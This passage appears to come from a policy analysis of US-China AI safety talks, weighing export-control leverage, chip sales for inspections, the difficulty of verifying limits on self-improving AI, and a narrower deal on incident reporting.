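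But Amodei wants the United States to pursue these talks while "holding the line on export controls." If Washington won't relax the controls whatever China agrees to, it can't use them to reward an agreement. Washington could still threaten to tighten them, but a government that expects new restrictions anyway has little reason to make concessions. Selling China chips in exchange for inspections, however, would shrink the US lead, so safety advocates have to decide how much of it they would trade for an agreement.

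Chinese policy makes the offer less valuable. Beijing held back most of the H200s that Washington had approved, because it wanted companies to buy domestic chips. It might accept newer Blackwell chips, but the version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that Congress was considering in December would block those sales for at least 18 months. The leverage will also shrink as Huawei's output grows.

Verification would be harder than with most arms agreements. One of Amodei's levels is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he compares to the Cold War treaties that capped nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missile launchers, but The New Indian Express objects that a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Location checks on chips could not tell the two apart either.

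A smaller bargain is more realistic. The trade truce and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule expire on January 10, 2027. In return for another extension, the United States could ask China to require its AI companies to report serious incidents and to pass the worst reports through the new channel. China would probably ask the United States to impose the same requirement on American companies, which American safety advocates also want.
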